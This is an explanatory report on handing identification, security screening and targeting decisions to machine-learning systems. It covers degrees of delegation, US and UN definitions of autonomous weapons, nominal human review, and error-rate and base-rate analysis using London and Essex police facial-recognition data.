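# Delegating identification, security and weapons decisions to AI: reliability and accountability

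## Which decisions are handed to machines, and how far

Police forces, border agencies, schools and armed forces use machine-learning software to identify people, judge whether someone poses a threat, and choose what to attack. Some of this software only produces a list for an officer to read, while some opens a passport gate or fires a gun. Delegation here means letting a machine's output settle, in rule or in practice, what happens to a person or a target. It comes in degrees, and the degree set by the rules can differ considerably from what happens on a busy shift. Agencies tend to describe their systems according to the rules, under which a human makes the final decision. Whether this is a real safeguard depends on what the human receives from the machine and what happens if the human does nothing.

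### How an image becomes an alert

Most of these systems contain a trained classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories using a rule derived from examples rather than written by a programmer. To build one that detects handguns, developers collect many pictures that people have labelled "handgun" or "no handgun". The program computes a number, called the score, for each picture. A training procedure compares the score with the label and slightly adjusts the program's internal settings to bring the two closer. After many rounds, the developers freeze the settings, and the program then performs the same arithmetic on every new picture. The score is higher the more a picture resembles the handgun examples in the features the program learned to use during training, which may not be the features a person would look at.

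Face recognition works slightly differently, because nobody can train a separate category for every person. The software converts each face image into a list of numbers, often called a template. Developers train it so that templates from two photographs of the same person are closer together than templates from photographs of different people. The closeness of two templates is the similarity score. This score is a position on the vendor's own scale, so 0.91 does not mean a 91% chance that the two pictures show the same person, and another vendor's 0.91 may mean something else. Systems that screen travellers take a record (a route, a booking date, a document history) and produce a risk score, though some of them apply rules that officials wrote by hand, with little or no machine learning.

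A system can act on a score only after someone sets a threshold, the value above which it reports a match or raises an alert. Suppose a street camera compares four passers-by with a list of wanted people, and their best scores are 0.91, 0.78, 0.66 and 0.41. A threshold of 0.80 produces one alert, and a threshold of 0.60 produces three. If the person who scored 0.78 is on the list, the higher threshold causes a false negative, a missed match. If the person who scored 0.66 is not on the list, the lower threshold causes a false positive, a report of a match that does not exist. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. A single threshold can avoid both errors only if the scores of people on the list do not overlap with the scores of people who are not.

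Even the most automatic of these systems reflects a human decision about how many mistakes of each kind to tolerate. The person who made it usually did so in advance, for all cases at once, and never meets the people it affects.

### Who uses these systems, and what an alert sets off

Three tasks go by the name of facial recognition, and an error means something different in each.

Verification compares a face with one claimed identity. Border agencies use it at automated passport gates, where a camera photographs the traveller and software scores how closely the picture matches the one on the passport's chip. If the score clears the threshold, the gate opens. If not, the traveller goes to an officer at a desk. Here a false positive lets an impostor through, and a false negative delays the rightful holder in a queue.

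An identification search compares a face with every record in a database. A detective might run a still from a shop camera or a phone against police custody photographs or, in some places, driving-licence photographs. The software returns a list of candidates ranked by score. Officially, the list is only a lead, and the investigator picks a candidate, looks for other evidence, perhaps shows the photograph to a witness, and may then seek an arrest. But a search set to return ten candidates returns ten even if the person in the still is not in the database, so the top candidate may be just the stranger who looks most similar.

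Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police use it from vans in busy streets. An alert shows two pictures side by side on an officer's device, and the officer decides within moments whether to stop the person and ask who they are. Some shops run similar systems against lists of suspected thieves, and staff may respond to an alert by asking a customer to leave. In both settings, a false match can lead to someone who is not on the list being stopped or asked to leave.

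The security group is more mixed. Some schools use software that scans camera footage for visible guns. When it raises an alert, the image typically goes to school staff or the vendor's monitoring centre, where someone decides whether to call the police, who may arrive armed. At the entrances of schools, stadiums and hospitals, people walk between sensors, and a classifier estimates whether the metal they carry is more like a weapon or a laptop. If it raises an alert, a guard searches the person's bag. Border agencies such as US Customs and Border Protection screen passenger data before a flight lands or even leaves. A high risk score can lead to questioning, a luggage search or a refusal to let the traveller board, and the traveller seldom learns that there was a score.

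Decision-support systems are one of two sorts of software that armed forces use. They gather intelligence, rank it and propose targets, and a person formally decides whether to strike. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit body, of ten of the more than 300 Pentagon projects that use AI. The ten projects' tasks included identifying battlefield targets automatically, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. An alert from such a system moves an object or a person closer to a strike, with some human checking along the way.

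An autonomous weapon system goes further because, once someone activates it, it can select and attack targets without further human action, so there may be no alert for anyone to read. The operator may not know which target it will strike, or when or where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Such weapons predate the current interest in AI. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles, entered service in 1980. According to Sari (2026), in a working paper on target selection, it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at threats, then assesses whether it destroyed them, without operator input during the engagement.

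### Four degrees of delegation

For delegation, the most important difference among these uses is what happens when the person in charge does nothing. Delegation can be divided into four degrees on this basis.

At the first degree of delegation, the machine recommends an action and a person decides whether to carry it out. At the second, the machine prepares an action but performs it only if a person approves. At the third, the machine acts unless a person vetoes in time. At the fourth, the machine acts without anyone reviewing the individual case first.

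| Degree | If the person does nothing | Usual phrase | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine recommends | Nothing happens | In the loop, loosely | A ranked list of faces on a detective's screen |
| Acts only on approval | Nothing happens | In the loop | A drone that holds fire until its operator consents |
| Acts unless vetoed | The act goes ahead | On the loop | A ship's gun in automatic mode with an operator watching |
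| Acts with no review | The act goes ahead | Out of the loop | A munition that hunts for targets beyond radio contact |

The degrees apply to individual decisions, so one machine can operate at several of them. A passport gate admits a matching traveller at the fourth degree, because nobody reviews the case before the gate opens. It refuses a traveller at the first degree, because a failed match only sends the traveller to an officer. Phalanx changes degree when its operator switches modes. A human normally controls it directly, but the operator puts it in automatic mode when more missiles come in than a person could track.

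The degree of delegation also can't be determined from the hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discusses the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can reportedly find, track and attack a target by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", which would be the third degree, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on whether to engage, which is the second. The article compares it with the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target to crash into). Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U as autonomous, and it reportedly selects and engages targets where no radio signal reaches it. The two drones have similar capabilities, but their owners have made different choices about what to let them do.

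### The trouble with the loop

The phrases in the table's third column come from viewing decision-making as a cycle of finding, choosing and acting. A human "in the loop" is a necessary step in the cycle, and a human "on the loop" supervises it and can interrupt it. Just Security matches the first phrase roughly to the US military's category of semi-autonomous weapons and the second to the military's category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

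Some defence writers would like to drop the "human in the loop" vocabulary. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that it suggests continuous human oversight of each use of force, which even ordinary weapons do not have. His hypothetical example is an air-to-air missile with an AI-enabled seeker. A commander authorises the use of force and a pilot launches the missile, which then searches for its target and cannot be called back. Nobody is in the loop after launch, but that was already true of older radar-guided missiles, which few people thought of as machines that make decisions. He also finds the phrase ambiguous, since an official who promises a human in the loop may mean that someone approves the mission (the operational loop) or that someone approves the shot (the tactical loop). Horowitz prefers to speak of human judgment before the weapon goes into use. He has a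 stake in this, since he worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023 and, he says, deliberately left out the words "human in the loop".

The complaint about ambiguity seems right, but the proposed replacement has weaknesses too. "Appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in the US policy, has no agreed definition, and Just Security notes that US diplomats in 2016 described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level varies with the setting. The standard also allows the human decision to come long before any particular attack. A commander who sends aircraft to destroy any bomber they find in a war zone has exercised judgment about the mission, but not about whether the object on the sensor at a given moment is a bomber. In the terms used above, the commander has made the general decision and delegated the particular ones at the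 fourth degree. That may be sensible, but neither "judgment" nor "loop" makes clear which decisions have been delegated.

### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

Governments have tried to define in writing where autonomy begins. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". This includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can stop but which do not need a person's approval to engage a target. A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not.

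The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that these definitions depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself, therefore arguably meets the definition, while a far more sophisticated drone that attacks only with its operator's consent may not.

The UN characterisation of these weapons comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, describes a system that combines one or more weapons with other technology and can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in to do any of the three.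 The group revised this characterisation in its last session and adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. Just before the adoption, its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how the group understood the new wording, and his explanation is in a machine-made UN transcript.

The most visible difference is that the UN wording adds "identify" to the US definition's "select and engage". Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, reports that the word divided delegations in September 2025, when an earlier draft had only "select and engage". Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, records its return. Three functions are harder to satisfy than two, so a state could argue that a weapon falls outside the UN wording because a human, or some other system, identified the target. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the US directive's glossary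 defines target selection as the identification of a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement, so "select" in the US sense already includes much of "identify".

A deeper difference is whether a weapon is classified by what it can do or by what it is intended to do. The Chair stated that the words "is capable of" govern the whole UN characterisation, so the designers' purpose and the system's primary function do not matter. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and primary function and did not adopt them. The US definition of an autonomous weapon also uses the word "can", but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon "is intended" to do. In practice, a weapon may therefore leave the autonomous category because of how its owner means to use it. By one account, the operator of the Altius always makes the final call. Just Security treats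 the Altius as a weapon that could be autonomous but that its users reportedly run as a semi-autonomous one. On the Chair's reading, a drone capable of the full sequence falls within the characterisation however its owner runs it. It is less clear how he would classify a drone whose software blocks it from firing without consent, if a later update could lift the block.

The two texts have moved close together on how to treat a weapon that attacks what a human picked out. Such a weapon should not count as autonomous, but neither text should exempt a weapon given only a general description. The December draft stated that an operator does not take a system out of the characterisation just by setting the target's parameters. The September text mentions a "specific group of targets", which the Chair explained as a group determined by the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack,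 such as a particular formation. If they name only a class, and the system works out which objects belong to it, the system stays inside the characterisation. The United States draws nearly the same line, between a formation of tanks and a model of tank.

There is a legal reason to draw the line there. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that the duty in the law of armed conflict to verify a target concerns the specific object under attack. Even when mobile rocket launchers are known to be lawful targets, a person or machine must still judge whether the object on the sensor is a rocket launcher or an ice-cream van.

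Even so, the distinction can be hard to apply. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the swarm is still attacking the group that a human selected or searching an area for members of a class. The American definition does not settle the case, and the Chair's explanation does not obviously settle it either.

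Neither the US directive nor the UN characterisation is final. A White House memorandum has ordered a review of the directive. The Chair calls the characterisation a working one, and Turkey put on record that it regards it as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. Campaigners told Reuters that states had weakened the text in the last hours of the talks (*States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*). *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the treaty's members gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument and left its legal status open.

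### "A person signs off"

All of this concerns what rules and designs provide for. People often argue that the first two degrees involve no delegation, because a person signs off on every case and so the machine decides nothing.

1. A machine's output settles a case only if no human decision stands between the output and the act.
2. In this system, no act follows until a person approves it.
3. To approve an act is to decide on it.
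4. So a human decision always stands in between, and the machine's output settles nothing.

The second premise is a fact about the system, and it is often true. The weak point is the third.

Software at a hypothetical border agency scores incoming travellers and recommends some of them for a search. The rules forbid any search that a human reviewer has not approved. In one shift, the reviewer receives 400 recommendations, each with a score, a short list of reasons and a link to the traveller's file. Reading a file takes about two minutes, so reading all of them would take more than thirteen hours. She spends about six seconds on each recommendation, opens no files, and approves all 400.

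If a device that waited six seconds and pressed "approve" replaced the reviewer, officers would search the same 400 people and let everyone else through as before. They would not have searched a traveller whom the software had scored lower, but they would still have searched one whose file contained an obvious innocent explanation. The machine's output settles the case, meaning that what happens to the travellers depends on that output and not on anything the reviewer contributes.

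The argument works only if "decide" changes meaning partway through. If it means no more than pressing the button, then the person who pressed it did decide, since she could have refused. But the first premise is then no longer plausible, because the machine's output can settle everything even when someone has to press a button before the act. If "decide" means weighing the case in a way that could have come out differently, the first premise is reasonable, but the third is false of her.

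The reviewer may approve everything because the software is always right, in which case a careful reviewer would have the same record. A 100% approval rate therefore proves little by itself. Speed is also weak evidence, since six seconds may be enough to see that an umbrella is not a rifle. A careful reviewer differs from the device in how she would respond to a wrong recommendation, and an agency could test this by slipping some into her queue. The reviewer in the example would clearly approve them, because she did not open the files containing the evidence that might have changed her mind.

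Her power to refuse still has some value, since she could start using it tomorrow and it may matter a great deal in judging who should answer for a wrongful search. But it does not change what decided today's 400 cases.

Decisions can be delegated by rule or in practice. They are delegated by rule when the regulations or the design let the output take effect without anyone's approval, as at the third and fourth degrees, and in practice when the output settles what happens, whatever the rules provide. The reviewer works under a second-degree rule, but in practice the delegation is fourth-degree. There can also be less delegation in practice than the rules allow. A supervisor who can only veto, but has ten minutes per case and usually uses them, may shape outcomes far more than someone whose approval is required but who has six seconds to give it.

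Whether official rules cover this case depends on their wording. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the US Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or denials of benefits, although a recent revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive even its prohibitions. If "solely" means that no human took part, the reviewer's approvals would satisfy the rule on paper. The same revision requires human oversight wherever an AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. That phrase fits her case much better because it concerns what the decision rests on rather than who was present. But the required remedy is human oversight, which her agency would say it already has.

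The manual shows whether the rules delegate a decision to a machine, but establishing whether people delegate it in practice requires records of how long reviewers spend, what they open, how often they refuse, and what they do with recommendations known to be wrong. Such records may not exist. In an audit described by KJZZ, three of the ten Pentagon officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

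## Error rates, thresholds and rare targets

The harm an inattentive reviewer lets through depends on how often the software is wrong. Vendors and agencies tend to report this as a single percentage, but "accuracy" can refer to several rates. A system can do very well on one of them even if most of its alerts are mistakes.

### Two errors, one threshold

The best-known tests of face recognition come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). To test verification, the one-to-one comparison that a passport gate makes, a tester has the software score many pairs of photographs, knowing which pairs show the same person. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that score below it. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) writes these rates as FMR(T) and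 FNMR(T) because neither can be calculated until someone chooses a threshold, T.

Suppose a tester runs the same software at three thresholds on 1,000 same-person pairs and a million different-person pairs. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Same-person pairs rejected | False non-match rate | Different-person pairs accepted | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
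| 0.60 | 2 | 0.2% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 10 | 1% | 10 | 0.001% |
| 0.80 | 60 | 6% | 1 | 0.0001% |

An error rate is informative only alongside the other error rate at the same threshold. A salesperson could truthfully claim that this product accepts 99.8% of rightful users and that it makes one false match in a million. No customer will get both, because the first figure comes from the top row and the second from the bottom row.

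The best row depends on the job. NIST notes, for example, that a false positive rate that is fine on a phone could cause many disruptions a day at an airport or a prison. Few strangers ever try to unlock a particular phone, while a busy airport may process tens of thousands of people in a morning.

Database searches need their own pair of error rates, since one search involves many comparisons and the right person may not be in the database. NIST defines the false negative identification rate as the share of searches for people in the database that fail to return the right record at or above the threshold. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return any record at or above the threshold. When a news report says that software identified a man "at 85 percent accuracy", as one did about a wrongful arrest in Florida, the number is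 almost certainly a similarity score rather than either of these rates. NIST, too, warns against reading similarity scores as probabilities.

### Why a candidate list always names someone

According to the National Physical Laboratory (2025), the UK's measurement institute, an identification search generally has two settings, the number of top matches to return and the threshold score a record must reach to be included. If the threshold is switched off, a detective who asks for ten candidates gets ten, even when searching for a man no agency has ever photographed. The software ranks the records by score without checking whether the top one is a good match or just the least bad one.

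Such a search has a false positive identification rate of 100% by NIST's definition, because every search for someone who isn't in the database returns somebody. Its false negative rate can still be very low, since the right record only has to appear in the top ten. A headline accuracy figure for this kind of search therefore reflects only how often it misses people who are in the database, and doesn't help the detective judge whether the culprit is one of them.

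With a threshold, the search could return no names. It would also miss more true matches, especially when the picture is a dark still from a shop camera and even the right record scores poorly. Investigators who see the list as a source of leads may reasonably prefer to have the ten names. Without a threshold, though, the top name is evidence of little more than resemblance. UK law enforcement bodies make more than 300,000 requests a year for searches of recorded images, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

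### Look-alikes in a large database

The more records a search covers, the more strangers have a chance to match. If N is the number of records and m is the false match rate for a single comparison, the expected number of false matches in one search is roughly N × m.

Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes a database of about 15 million police mugshots and 25 million driving-licence photographs, which the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, runs and 221 agencies can search. At a false match rate of one in a million, a common test setting, a search of those 40 million records would produce about 40 false matches, though the Florida system may use a different setting. That error rate would be excellent at a passport gate, but in this database it would leave the right record, if it is there at all, among about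 40 wrong ones.

The chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − m)^N, which for these numbers is practically 100%. To bring it down to 1%, the sheriff's office would need a threshold at which only about one comparison in four billion gives a false match. In a search without a threshold, a larger database makes an innocent top candidate more convincing, because the best match among 40 million strangers will usually look more like the culprit than the best match among 40,000.

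The second formula assumes that every comparison has the same chance of a false match, and that a false match with one record makes a false match with another neither more nor less likely. The first formula, N × m, requires only that m is the true average false match rate for the picture and records in question. It gives the expected number of false matches, which is the sum of the probabilities for each comparison, whether or not the comparisons are independent.

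The difference matters because false matches tend to cluster. A blurred picture of an ordinary-looking face may resemble hundreds of records, while a sharp picture of an unusual face resembles none. If one search in five gives 200 false matches and the other four give none, the average is still 40 per search, but the chance that a search produces any is 20% rather than nearly 100%. Repeated photographs of one person also cause clustering, since a stranger who resembles one of them probably resembles the rest. Photographs of relatives have the same effect, and NIST (2022) separately tested whether algorithms can tell twins apart.

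Even the simpler formula can mislead if m comes from a test on different people, because false match rates vary between demographic groups. The coin-tossing model is also a poor guide to some software. Most one-to-many algorithms compute N separate scores, sort them and return those above the threshold, but NIST notes that a significant minority do not. The figure of 40 look-alikes is therefore best read as an estimate of scale.

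### What the NIST rankings measure

NIST's evaluation of one-to-one algorithms includes two tests close to what a border agency does. One matches visa application photographs with pictures taken live at the border, and the other matches live border pictures with earlier ones. ROC, an American vendor, reports that it came third in the world on this benchmark. The ranking compares false non-match rates at a threshold where the false match rate is one in a million, and holding one error rate fixed like this is the proper way to compare the other.

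IDEMIA Public Security (2026), whose parent company's algorithms run the Florida system, announced in August that it ranked first in every mugshot category of NIST's latest database search results. These categories include NIST's largest search test, against 12 million identities. The company also ranked first on visa and border images, where it says it made over 40% fewer identification errors than its 2025 entry.

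These are vendors' accounts of their own successes, and they mostly give positions in a ranking. A police force that wants to know how many mistakes to expect needs the error rates. A 40% improvement could mean going from ten misses per thousand searches to six, or from one to 0.6. The threshold also matters. One false match in a million comparisons would mean about 12 false matches per search of a 12-million-person database, so a search that is supposed to return only the right person has to use a far stricter threshold than a passport gate.

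Test results also depend on the choice of images. In its March 2021 edition, NIST (2021) removed some images that didn't belong in the mugshot test, mostly profile views, tattoos that contained faces, faces on T-shirts, and photographs on the wall behind the person. Every algorithm's miss rate fell, even though the algorithms were the same. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, calls NIST's tests a good starting point and advises forces to test their own algorithm on operationally realistic data.

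### When almost nobody is on the list

To work out how often its alerts will be right, a force needs to know the base rate as well as both of its error rates. The base rate is the share of people passing the camera who are on the watchlist.

Call the base rate p, the detection rate s (the share of listed people who set off an alert) and the false positive rate f (the share of unlisted people who do). In a crowd of M people, pM are on the list and spM of them trigger correct alerts. The other (1 − p)M are not on the list, and they trigger f(1 − p)M false alerts. Precision is the number of correct alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and M cancels out:

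precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, 10 of them are on the watchlist, and the system detects 90% of those 10. It raises nine correct alerts. If the false positive rate is 0.1%, it also raises about 100 false alerts from the other 99,990 people. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is then only about 8%. If the false positive rate is a hundred times lower, there is about one false alert and precision rises to about 90%.

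| People on the list, out of 100,000 | Detection rate | False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.001% | 9 | about 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.1% | 10 | about 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | about 99 | 90% |

The third row shows that perfect detection barely helps. The fourth row uses the same software and threshold as the first, and its precision is 90% only because more wanted people passed the camera. So no vendor can promise a precision without knowing where the customer will put the camera and who will be on the list. As a rule of thumb, most alerts are correct only if f is smaller than s × p. With one listed person in 10,000 and 90% detection, f has to be below about 0.009%.

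A false positive rate of 0.1% means that an unlisted passer-by has a one in a thousand chance of setting off an alert. In the first row, a person who has set off an alert has a 92% chance of being unlisted. People often confuse these two conditional probabilities and conclude that the second is also one in a thousand.

The problem is much older than face recognition. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applies the same reasoning to lie-detector tests used to find major security risks. It uses a "false positive index", the number of false positives for each true positive, and tabulates it for four base rates. In the camera example, the index is about 11 at the higher false positive rate and about 0.1 at the lower one.

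### London's alerts

London's Metropolitan Police publish enough data to try the formula on a real system. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 10 false alerts among more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, a rate of 0.0003%. It also reports 962 arrests, and the force says none of them followed from a false alert. Officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

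More recent figures come from the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a table of nearly 300 deployments up to 16 October 2026. The watchlist usually held between 17,000 and 19,000 people, and the threshold was 0.64 throughout. The rows add up to about 4.65 million faces, 2,878 alerts and 17 confirmed false alerts.

The 17 false alerts amount to one for every 273,000 faces scanned, or 0.0004%, and one for every 169 alerts, or 0.6%. The second rate is about 1,600 times the first because the cameras scanned about 1,600 faces for every alert. A shopper who wonders how likely the cameras are to flag her wrongly needs the per-face rate, while an officer looking at an alert and the person the officer is about to stop need the per-alert rate.

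The false alert rate and the share of alerts that are wrong can differ even more in small deployments. At Cricklewood Broadway on 3 August, the system scanned an estimated 3,500 faces and raised six alerts, one of them false. The force recorded a false alert rate of 0.028%, but about 17% of the alerts were wrong. The people who compile these percentages also get confused by them. The table lists 0.00008% for Uxbridge on 1 October, but one false alert among 12,308 faces is 0.008%, a hundred times as much.

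The force's records have a few other weaknesses. The number of faces is an estimate and counts a person again each time they walk past. About 50 alerts are in a column headed "true alerts unconfirmed", and another 13 or so are in no column. Even if all of these were false, fewer than 3% of all alerts would be wrong. The count of 17 is also small enough that chance alone could easily have made it 10 or 27. Still, nearly all of the alerts at this threshold, on these streets, were correct. In 2020, by contrast, 87.5% of the force's alerts were false, according to South West Londoner.

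A correct alert only means that the software found the right face. All 12 alerts in Ilford on 6 January were correct. Seven led to arrests, two had other outcomes, and officers took no action on the remaining three.

The low false alert rate also gives an idea of how strict the threshold is. Comparing 4.65 million faces with a list of about 18,000 people takes more than 80 billion comparisons. At one false match per million comparisons, the Met would have had over 80,000 false alerts. It had 17, which implies a rate of about one in five billion, if the search works as a series of separate comparisons.

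The same precision would not necessarily hold elsewhere. About one face in 1,600 in the Met's data produced a correct alert, so wanted people were several times more common than in the example of 10 in 100,000, presumably in part because the force mostly sends its vans to what it classes as crime hotspots. If it moved the same system to places where wanted people were a hundred times rarer, and both error rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 99.4% to about 63%.

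In a six-month trial of live facial recognition at some of London's busiest railway stations, the British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces and got a single alert, which was false (Biometric Update, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). The trial cost over £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time. Its false alert rate was at most 0.0002% per face, about half the Metropolitan Police's rate. One alert is far too few to estimate precision, but the trial shows that a system can have a very low false alert rate per face without finding anyone on its watchlist.

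### The people the system misses

The transport police figures don't show why there was only one alert. Perhaps hardly anyone on the watchlist used those stations on those days, or perhaps some did and the software missed them. The Met's table doesn't show whether its software missed anyone either. It records true and false alerts, but not people on the watchlist who walked past without triggering one, because nobody knows who they were.

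The missing number is s, the detection rate. The College of Policing defines it as the share of people on the watchlist who trigger an alert, out of those who "are known to have passed" through the camera's zone. On an ordinary street, the police don't know which people on the watchlist have passed. They can measure the rate by adding volunteers to the list and sending them past the camera. Without such a test, a low false alert rate is weak evidence of a good system, since any force can reach zero false alerts by raising the threshold until the camera never alerts.

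The harm from a miss depends on what would have happened without the machine. If live facial recognition misses a wanted man, he remains at large, as he would have with no camera there. A miss can still lose an important arrest. One man whom the Met arrested after an alert at the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival had been wanted for nearly ten years over the harassment of a woman. But a miss makes matters worse than before only if the police have cut back other ways of looking for wanted people.

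In verification, by contrast, a false non-match denies a person something they are entitled to. Because impostors are rare, even a low error rate can mean that most of the people refused are genuine. Suppose 100,000 travellers use automated passport gates, 10 of them are impostors, and the software has a false non-match rate of 1%. The gates refuse about 1,000 rightful passport holders, so even if they also catch all 10 impostors, 99% of the people they turn away are genuine. At an airport, those people queue to see an officer who can correct the mistake. If a welfare office used the same check before paying a benefit, and had no one to correct mistakes, about 1,000 people would go without money they were owed so that the office could stop 10 frauds.

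An agency that looks only at its average failure rate also can't tell who those people are. A 1% rate could mean that everyone fails about once in a hundred attempts, which is a nuisance, or that the same 1,000 people fail every time, perhaps because an injury has changed their faces or the photograph on file is poor.

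## Reliability outside the test

An error rate describes how software performed with particular cameras, pictures and people. Essex Police use Corsight's live facial recognition software with a threshold of 55 out of 100. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the software detected 89% of the people on the watchlist who walked past. In a University of Cambridge study at the same threshold, it detected 50.7%, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

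Both figures can be right, because the tests were run under different conditions. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) replayed video from five police deployments in the summer of 2022, all on sunny days. Its watchlist photographs were well lit, front-facing and taken on the same day as the video. The Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past working police vans in Chelmsford in February 2025. It is unclear whether these differences explain the whole gap. The Essex Data Ethics Committee's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record that the force was advised to bring the two teams together to look for an explanation.

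Reliability is how well a system does its job under stated conditions. For a street camera, the conditions include the light, the angle, the age of the reference photographs, the length of the watchlist and the people who walk past. Accuracy on a benchmark is reliability under the benchmark's conditions, so it predicts performance on a street well only if the conditions there are similar. Robustness is how little performance changes when the conditions do. A passport gate can be reliable without being robust, because the airport controls the lighting and makes travellers stand still. Street cameras operate without these controls, and even on the sunny days of NPL's tests, the detection rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus.

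### Poor pictures

Low light adds noise to an image, a steep angle hides part of the face, and a photograph of a screen picks up glare and the screen's pattern. The software still computes a template from these images, but if they lack the details that distinguish one face from another, the right person's match score tends to fall, and a stranger's may rise.

Essex Police recorded four false alerts in their first 76 deployments, and all four have some connection with the reference picture, according to *Equality impact assessment* by Jennings (2026), the detective superintendent who authorises the deployments. In October 2024, someone had uploaded a thumbnail instead of the original photograph. On 18 August 2025, the file was only 1.9 kilobytes, and the system should have refused it. On 23 August, the file was 9 kilobytes and the score was 55.19, barely over the threshold. On 26 August, the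 picture was a side view of a missing child. That file was 216 kilobytes, well above the recommended size, and the score was 75.46.

No sensible change to the threshold would have prevented the last of these. NPL found no false alerts above 61, even with a watchlist about 90 times as long as a typical Essex one. But NPL's watchlist consisted of custody photographs, which normally show the face from the front, so its results cannot be applied to side views.

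The force has since set a minimum width of 100 pixels for faces on the watchlist. This keeps out thumbnails, but a sharp side view can still pass. On its web page, Essex Police attributes all four false alerts to poor-quality images "rather than failures of the live matching process itself". That distinction helps an engineer looking for the fault, but it matters less to the person the officers stopped, because uploading pictures is part of using the system.

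### Inputs unlike the training data

Side views are an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in use and the examples in training. Training doesn't ensure good answers on inputs unlike those examples, and the program usually gives no warning, since it computes a score for any image. A school gun detector will score a dim picture of an umbrella even if its developers trained it only on pictures of well-lit handguns.

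Jennings cites the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights, which found that face recognition is significantly less accurate for children under 13, whose faces change quickly. Essex Police therefore generally leave them off watchlists unless there is a serious risk, such as a missing child. This exception means the force still uses the technology on children when a match matters most, despite its lower accuracy.

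Conditions can also change after a system passes a test. In 2020, many people began wearing masks within a few weeks, and software trained on uncovered faces had to process faces that were half covered.

### Old records

Even a clear reference photograph can be out of date. The European agency warned that the risk of a missed match grows when a child's photograph is more than five years old. Surgery, injury, illness or a gender transition can also raise that risk in adults. Jennings concedes that the force cannot prevent the resulting misses.

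Essex Police (2026) do not allow staff to load a watchlist more than 24 hours before a deployment. This helps keep the list of names current, but the photograph beside a name may still be ten years old. A name can also remain on the list when it shouldn't, for instance if a court has withdrawn a warrant and nobody has updated the record. The software would then match the face correctly and still send officers to the wrong person. Better face recognition can't fix this sort of error, which also affects military target lists when a building's use has changed.

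### Deliberate deception

People may also try to fool a classifier so that it misses them or takes them for somebody else. Researchers have shown that carefully chosen changes to an image can alter a classifier's output even when a person would hardly notice them. This is possible partly because the classifier may rely on features that people ignore. Cruder methods, such as disguises and military decoys, are much older than machine learning.

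Ordinary error rates are a poor guide to how a system will perform against someone trying to deceive it. A rate measured on passers-by is an average over whichever faces happen to appear, but an attacker chooses what to show the camera. If one input in a million fools the system, an attacker who finds that input and can reuse it may succeed nearly every time. Testers therefore have to attack the system themselves, and even then, failing to find a way in does not prove that none exists.

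### Differences between groups

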